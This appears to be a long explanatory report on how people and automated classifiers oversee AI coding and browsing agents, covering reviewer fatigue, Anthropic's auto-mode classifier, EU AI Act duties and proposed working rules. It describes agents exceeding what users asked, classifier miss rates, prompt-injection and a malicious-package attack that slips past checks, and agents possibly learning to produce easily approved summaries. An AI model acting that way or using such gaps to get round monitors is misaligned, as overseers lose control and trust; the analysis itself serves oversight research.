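A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. If that is right, a single success restores complacency, and an occasional demonstration of failure won't keep anyone alert for long. But only six people did the tasks in the second order, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before and after a visible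 failure.

Better displays might make the work easier without making it more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 Microsoft employees. In the first study, people asked the agent how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent had estimated a child's price it couldn't find, and only three people noticed.

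The second study compared three ways of summarising what the agent had done. People spotted 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Relying on plans is therefore risky, because an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a price.

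The third study combined the best features in a new interface and compared it with the old one. People who correctly rejected an answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy was 77% instead of 73%, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one didn't help them catch more errors. It also made them more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6.

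### A model of a reviewer who tires

If people have only so much attention for prompts, sending them every action could be worse than sending them some. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, works this out with a simple model. Let r be the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, let load be the number of prompts she has reviewed so far, and let C be her capacity, the number she can review before she starts to tire:

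r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, load − C))

With C = 25, she catches everything for the first 25 prompts. Her catch rate then falls by two percentage points with each prompt until it levels off at 20%.

| Load | Reliability r |
|---|---|
| 25 or less | 1.0 |
| 35 | 0.8 |
| 45 | 0.6 |
| 55 | 0.4 |
| 65 or more | 0.2 |

In an invented example, an agent takes 100 actions in a day, and ten of them, evenly spread, are dangerous. If the developer reviews all 100, she catches 56% of the dangerous ones on average, so about 4.4 get through. Now suppose a filter automatically approves 60 of the actions, including one dangerous one. She reviews the other 40 and catches 94% of the nine dangerous ones on average. She misses about 0.5, so about 1.5 get through in total, including the one the filter approved.

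Each harmless prompt therefore uses up attention that the developer would otherwise have for a dangerous prompt later. The filter doesn't need to be very good. In the example, it could wrongly approve four of the ten dangerous actions, and the developer and the filter together would still do about as well as she would by reviewing everything.

Turan ran the model on 125 agent actions that he had labelled by hand. With a reviewer capacity of 25, the safest policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, while sending every action let 57% through. With a capacity of 50, the shares let through fell to 22% and 39%, but the safest policy still did not send every action to the reviewer. These shares are high partly because he chose difficult cases, and two-thirds of the actions were dangerous.

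Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not fit it to anyone's behaviour, so the model is not evidence that people tire in this way. He acknowledges this and calls for a study to measure it. The assumption that matters most is that a fresh reviewer is perfect. If the developer instead performed like Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of dangerous commands in her first 50 prompts and 5% after that, she would catch about 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions when reviewing all 100, and about 1.5 with the filter. Fewer prompts would still help, but more than eight dangerous actions would get through either way. Choosing what to show such a reviewer is not enough, and something else would have to block dangerous actions directly.

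The model also doesn't include recovery, so load only goes up. If a break reset the count to zero, a developer who rested after every 25 prompts would never miss anything, and breaks would work as well as the best filter. Nobody has tested whether a break restores people's scrutiny of prompts. An employer could test this by randomly assigning some developers a pause after every 25 prompts and planting harmless test items in everyone's sessions, as airports do.

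### How auto mode decides

Anthropic chose to replace the human reviewer for most actions. Auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, and on 22 October Anthropic said most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit the project without checks, because developers can reverse such edits. Other actions, including most commands, go to the classifier. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. A fast first stage flags doubtful actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual approval prompts return.

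Anthropic tested an early version on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own staff and on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage raises the software's threshold for flagging an action, just as an operator's threshold rises when false alarms annoy people. In signal detection theory, this threshold is measured by c, which rises from about −0.07 to 0.85. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%.

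In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A user who read the approval prompt would be well placed to catch this kind of mistake, because she knows what she meant.

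### The case for automated checks

People who click through prompts provide very little protection, and fatigue doesn't affect a classifier that checks the agent's actions. Many users have switched prompts off and would have no check at all without a classifier. Automated checks also let an agent work for hours while the developer does something else.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the difference may not come from the classifier.

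Anthropic also reports that none of 720 attempts at prompt injection (hiding instructions for the agent in a web page or file it reads) succeeded against its newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against those models without auto mode, which leaves the classifier little to improve, so the test is better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

### The case against, and what is left for the person

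The classifier misses some attacks, and a command that gets past it for one user may work on everyone. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it at first missed 12% of deliberately difficult attacks, and 7% after changes. Willison describes an attack that he thinks no version of auto mode could stop, in which the instructions for testing a software package tell the agent to run a second, malicious package. He would rather limit what agents can reach, so that a wrong approval does little harm.

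When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would persuade them to give agents more freedom, more than half called for agents whose actions are bounded, observable or reversible. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, limits the damage whether or not anyone is paying attention. Anthropic points out that sandboxes take work to set up and that they stop the agent from doing anything that needs the network.

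Automated checks should increase the share of prompts that concern dangerous actions. Suppose that ten of 10,000 actions are dangerous and that the classifier performs as it did in Anthropic's early test. It would block about eight of the ten, along with 40 harmless actions. If a person reviewed those 48 blocked actions, about one in six would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand of all actions. The prevalence effect suggests that the reviewer would take them more seriously, although Yan's experiment is a reason not to count on this. The reviewer would never see the two dangerous actions that the classifier allowed.

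In practice the developer sees even fewer prompts, because the agent usually responds to a block by trying something else. This saves her time, but she learns little about what the agent attempts or how often the check fails. Bainbridge's warning about lost practice applies to her too. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer who has decided to examine one important change is in a much better position to judge it than one answering her sixtieth prompt of the afternoon, but she needs to know in advance which change that is.

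Some developers go back to monitoring the agent when they have fewer prompts to answer. Wu and colleagues cite records of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of answering every request, may be a sensible use of their attention. It also requires them to notice without a prompt when a usually reliable system starts to go wrong. Most developers in the survey said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

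## Legal duties and proposed working rules for people who oversee AI

Developers who use coding agents mostly decide for themselves how closely to watch them. In the European Union, organisations that use AI for certain sensitive purposes will soon be legally required to appoint people to oversee it. The law specifies what those people must be able to do but doesn't limit how long they may work without a break. Researchers have proposed working rules to fill this gap, although most of their evidence comes from other jobs.

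### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act's main oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used in hiring, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and AI built into products such as medical devices. Writing software is not by itself a listed use, so these duties won't cover most developers who use coding agents.

The EU had planned to apply the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026. The law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the EU published an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, nine days before that date. According to the leasing industry body Leaseurope, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products.

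The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
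- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets separate duties for the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer. The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions, choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need.

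Knowing about automation bias only weakly protects people against it. In the process-plant experiment by Bahner and colleagues, trainees who had only been told that the alarms might fail relied on them more than trainees who had seen them fail. A deployer could go beyond the minimum by letting overseers experience realistic errors in training. The 2026 amendment weakened a related duty to train staff. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to take measures to support its development, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

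### Two people for biometric matches

Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two competent people must separately verify and confirm it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, so this could exempt many of the most important uses. The person operating the system can be one of the two, according to the Act's explanatory text, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

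Under this rule, both people must agree before anyone acts, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. A second reader of mammograms, by contrast, can raise a concern that the first reader missed. Suppose each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their errors are independent, together they confirm 4% of the false matches and 81% of the true ones.

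Their errors may well be correlated, since both people might see the same confidence score. With a correlation of 0.5, they would both confirm 12% of the false matches, three times as many as if their errors were independent. A deployer therefore gets the most from the rule if each person judges the match before seeing the other's answer.

### No numerical limits on hours, breaks or caseload

Articles 14 and 26 set no limit on an overseer's hours, time without a break or number of decisions reviewed. They have no equivalent of the 72-hour weekly limit for American nuclear operators or the 20-minute limit for European X-ray screeners, though technical standards and official guidance can add detail to the Act. Article 26, as published by activeMind.legal, also preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" in implementing the supplier's oversight measures.

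General employment law still applies. EU rules on working time entitle most employees to a break if they work more than six hours in a day, and a 1990 directive requires employers to interrupt screen work periodically with breaks or other tasks. Neither rule is based on how long someone can check an AI system's output reliably.

An employer could therefore give a well-trained recruiter full authority to overrule an AI system, then ask her to check 400 of its decisions in an eight-hour day. She would have 72 seconds for each, without breaks. A regulator might conclude that she lacked the "necessary support", but the employer could not work out the limit from the Act.

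Article 14 lets suppliers specify oversight measures for deployers to carry out, and Article 26 requires deployers to follow the supplier's instructions. A supplier that tested its system with real overseers could therefore set a maximum caseload or session length. But suppliers have a commercial reason not to, since a system that needs more staff is harder to sell.

Leaving numerical limits out of the Act is defensible. A doctor who reads scans at her own pace and a guard who watches for camera alerts at night don't need the same breaks, and the X-ray evidence suggests that a good limit depends on workload. But the EU could require each deployer to set its own limits and justify them, as British air traffic control providers must.

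### Proving that oversight works

Many deployers seem to treat oversight as a matter of job titles. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that teams point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight properly. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person has enough time to do the job or notices errors.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a more demanding standard. They judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they include the time available among the conditions for success. They also distinguish real-time checks on individual decisions from reviews of how a system behaves over days or weeks. These reviews come too late to stop a particular bad decision, but they don't require anyone to watch a screen for a rare fault, and they can reveal patterns that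 nobody could see in a single case, such as unfairness to one group.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible compliance tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive measurements of whether oversight is effective. An organisation could measure effectiveness by planting wrong outputs and counting how many its overseers catch. If they caught 50 out of 100, their true catch rate would probably be between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to expose a serious problem. The organisation would also have to count how often the overseers rejected correct outputs, because an overseer who rejected everything would catch every error.

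### Proposed rules for breaks, rotation and training

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) give the most detailed list of working rules for AI overseers. They argue that overseeing AI wears down the attention, judgement and skill that the job requires, and that designers and employers currently make this worse. They want designers to build in pauses and better displays, and employers to change how overseers work. The table lists the main measures for employers and the sources the paper cites for them.

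| Measure | Main sources cited | Do they concern AI oversight? |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced breaks | Helton and Russell's experiment with ovals | No |
| Rotation between tasks, or between working with and without AI | The 1996 experiment on returning briefly to manual control; a 2013 study of boredom among people supervising unmanned vehicles | No, but both concern supervising automation |
| Shifts | US limits on airline pilots' hours | No, and this is a regulation, not a study |
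| Training people to notice their own lapses | An article on fast and slow thinking in people and machines; a study of AI tools and critical thinking | Only indirectly |
| Regular practice without AI | A paper on AI's gradual harms to workers; a medical journal's editorial | They concern work with AI, but are not trials of practice |
| Planted errors that trigger rest or retraining | Studies of test images at airports | No |
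| Separate roles, and rewards for careful checking | A 2024 paper on what makes human oversight effective | Yes, but it is an argument, not an experiment |

None of these sources appears to test its measure on people who oversee AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues have better evidence for the problem, including interviews with developers who oversee coding agents. They present the list as a starting point for research, but also urge employers to adopt these or similar measures now. Acting now is reasonable for cheap measures such as short breaks, but less so for those that need many more staff. Even breaks may do little for people who approve most of the dangerous commands before they have had time to tire, as Anthropic's 1,053 testers did.

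Rotation between assisted and unassisted work looks more promising because it could serve several purposes. If a claims handler decided every tenth case herself before seeing the AI's recommendation, she would practise her skills and the employer could compare her decisions with the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues separately recommend recording one's own view first to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The employer would have to pay for the extra time, and someone would have to work out who was right when she and the AI disagreed.

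*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, proposes making practice without AI an institutional requirement instead of leaving it to individuals. It compares this to a duty on pilots to fly regularly without autopilot, but in the United States the FAA only recommends the practice. The article's main argument, which is stronger, is that a regulation can guarantee that someone is able to intervene but not that they can still tell when they should.

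Training people to notice their own fatigue is probably the weakest measure on the list, because people can misjudge their alertness, as NASA's pilots did. Mitchell and colleagues recognise part of this problem when they point out that breaks, rotation and planted errors don't depend on the overseer's judgement at the time, so these measures can still work as it declines.

### What one missed test can reveal

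Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a rotation or retraining. How sensible this is depends on how much a single miss reveals. Suppose that overseers are tired a fifth of the time, and that they miss 50% of planted errors when tired and 15% when alert. After a miss, the chance that an overseer is tired is:

0.2 × 0.5 / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 45%

More than half the misses would therefore come from alert people. An unnecessary five-minute break does little harm, but a manager would struggle to justify compulsory retraining after one miss.

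The test is much less informative if people miss most errors anyway. Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands early in a session and 95% late in it. At those rates, a miss would raise the chance that the overseer is tired from 20% to only 22%. An employer whose overseers miss that many errors should fix the task before deciding who needs a rest.

The employer must also ensure that a missed test does no harm. Airport software reveals within seconds that a gun image is fake, but a planted error in a hiring system might affect a real applicant if nobody removes it. It is probably safest to use invented cases and block any action that follows from them.

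### Separate roles and incentives

Mitchell and colleagues want overseers to have no stake in getting the AI's work approved. A developer who approves her own agent's commands has such a stake. A colleague with no deadline might refuse more readily, but would know less about what the developer had asked for. When the classifier missed something in Anthropic's tests, it had often misjudged what the user had agreed to, and a separate human reviewer could make the same mistake. Separate reviewers therefore seem better suited to decisions with clear criteria, such as whether a payment exceeds a limit, than to routine coding commands.

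They also recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful checking, and rewarding high-quality oversight. The second is harder, because overseers rewarded for refusals will refuse more harmless actions, and those rewarded for slow reviews may just wait before they click. A score based on planted errors and planted correct items would be fairer, but the airport records suggest that employers need well over a hundred test items per person before such a score is reliable enough to affect someone's job.

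### Monitoring the overseers

Planting errors is one of several proposed ways to measure how well people oversee AI. An employer could also record how long each review takes, how often an overseer disagrees with the AI and whether she asks for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data for other purposes, such as performance evaluation. They also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people try to score well on it. For example, an overseer who knows her employer times her reviews can leave each one open while she does something else.

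The measures are also ambiguous. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a falling rate of disagreement could be a sign that an overseer has started to accept whatever the AI proposes. The rate can also fall because the AI makes fewer errors, even if the overseer is as careful as before. If the AI's error rate falls from 5% to 2% and she still catches 80% of errors, she rejects 1.6% of its outputs instead of 4%. Planted errors avoid this problem because the employer knows how many there were.

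Mitchell and colleagues mention "guardian agents", AI systems that would monitor the overseer for signs of declining oversight and alert them. In Europe, using these agents could create further legal duties, possibly including human oversight of the agents themselves, because the AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance.

Mitchell and colleagues leave open how to balance these risks against the benefits. Employers could publish results only for teams and use individual results only to offer a break, much as airlines protect pilots who report fatigue. But they might then have no way to deal with someone who neglects the job as badly as the operator in the Tempe crash did. Employers could instead agree with staff beforehand which findings have consequences, and leave ordinary lapses out of performance reviews.

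### Objections to the proposals

Mitchell and colleagues disagree with people who expect overseers to adapt to AI agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that judging a search result is much easier than following a multi-step plan while an agent carries it out, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The comparison with search engines does seem too optimistic, but some of their evidence for lasting harm is weak, including personal accounts published online and a study of brain activity in people writing essays with AI, which is a different task from oversight.

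Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and records of an agent's actions help, but they reject the objection that these will solve the problem. They argue that explanations can be wrong or increase misplaced trust, and that no display can make up for an exhausting schedule. The experiments on a web-browsing agent support the point about trust, because a new interface made people more confident without helping them reject more wrong answers.

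The most ambitious objection is that AI systems will become so well aligned with people's wishes that nobody will need to oversee them closely. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven and point out that laws and safety frameworks require oversight now. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Companies often train AI on people's approval, so if tired overseers approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, the company may train its agents to produce more of them, which would make oversight even harder. Mitchell and colleagues do not show that this has happened, but it is plausible, and it gives AI companies their own reason to care whether the people approving actions are alert.

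None of these replies considers whether software could do most of the checking. Mitchell and colleagues recommend supplementing human review with automated checks for matters that don't require judgement. Yet in Anthropic's study, a classifier stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. For coding agents, an employer might gain more from a good classifier than from any break schedule. For high-risk uses in Europe, the employer will still need a human overseer, so working conditions will matter.

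### The "brain fry" survey

Researchers from Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and the University of California, Riverside surveyed workers about the strain of using and overseeing AI. The sample was 1,488 US workers across large companies, according to BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*. The researchers define "brain fry" as mental fatigue from using or overseeing AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that 14% of respondents who used AI said they had experienced it. These workers described a buzzing feeling or mental fog, slower decisions and headaches.

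Oversight was one of the activities linked to strain. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘AI brain fry’ is real*, reports these differences:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Mental effort when AI work needed more oversight | 14% higher |
| Mental fatigue | 12% higher |
| Information overload | 19% higher |
| Intention to quit among workers with "brain fry" | 34%, compared with 25% of other workers |

In this survey, work that needed a lot of oversight included reading and interpreting AI-written text, whereas an agent that completed administrative tasks needed less. The complaints therefore seem closer to active fatigue from overload than to the passive fatigue of an operator watching a steady plant. People with this problem probably need fewer tools or decisions, and giving them extra tasks to keep them engaged could make it worse. Consistent with this, people who used up to three tools reported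 higher productivity, but those who used four or more reported much lower productivity.

The survey measured workers only once, so it can't show that oversight caused the fatigue. People with demanding jobs may have more AI output to check and be more tired for other reasons. Suppose that half of all workers have demanding jobs and rate their fatigue at 60, while the other half rate it at 50. If 80% of the first group and 20% of the second do a lot of oversight, those who do a lot will average 58 and the rest 52. That difference is about 12%, the same as in the survey, even though oversight has no effect in the example.

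The question about brain fry covered any fatigue people had ever experienced from excessive use of AI, so it counted one bad afternoon the same as daily headaches. Respondents also had to identify the cause of their fatigue, which is difficult after a long day of mixed work. The survey recorded what people said about their mistakes, not how many errors they missed. Fatigue alone can't establish that number, because people can check carefully while exhausted or approve everything while feeling fine.

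Even if brain fry caused the whole nine-point difference in intent to quit, it affected only 14% of AI users, so it would raise the share of all AI users who intend to quit by about 1.3 percentage points. Employers have a better reason to act if overload leads to serious mistakes, but the survey can't establish that it does.

Workers whose managers gave them training and support with AI reported less brain fry, though well-run teams may differ in other ways too. Berkeley researchers who studied a 200-person technology company for eight months suggest confining AI work to a set part of the day and pausing before difficult decisions. Doing all AI work in one block might reduce interruptions, but it would also lengthen time on task, so an employer would need to include breaks within the block.

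### What companies publish about staffing

The vendor guidance that Mitchell and colleagues examined offers little help to employers looking for a model. They report that Anthropic emphasises initial instructions and the agent's requests for help, while Salesforce and Amazon Web Services describe people's roles in oversight but not how people behave over long sessions. Waymo's published fatigue programme is a more useful example, but Waymo designed it for test drivers in cars, not for people who review agents' actions at a desk.

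To let outsiders judge their oversight, AI companies and large deployers could publish how many actions each reviewer handles in an hour, how long reviewers work without a break, what training they have, and how many planted errors and how many harmless items they reject. Caseload figures matter especially because agents can produce work faster than people can check it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the ways multi-agent systems can fail.

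A company can calculate whether it has such a shortage. If its agents send 600 actions an hour for review and a careful review takes two minutes, it needs 20 people reviewing at all times, before allowing for breaks. With only five reviewers, each action gets 30 seconds, however well trained they are.
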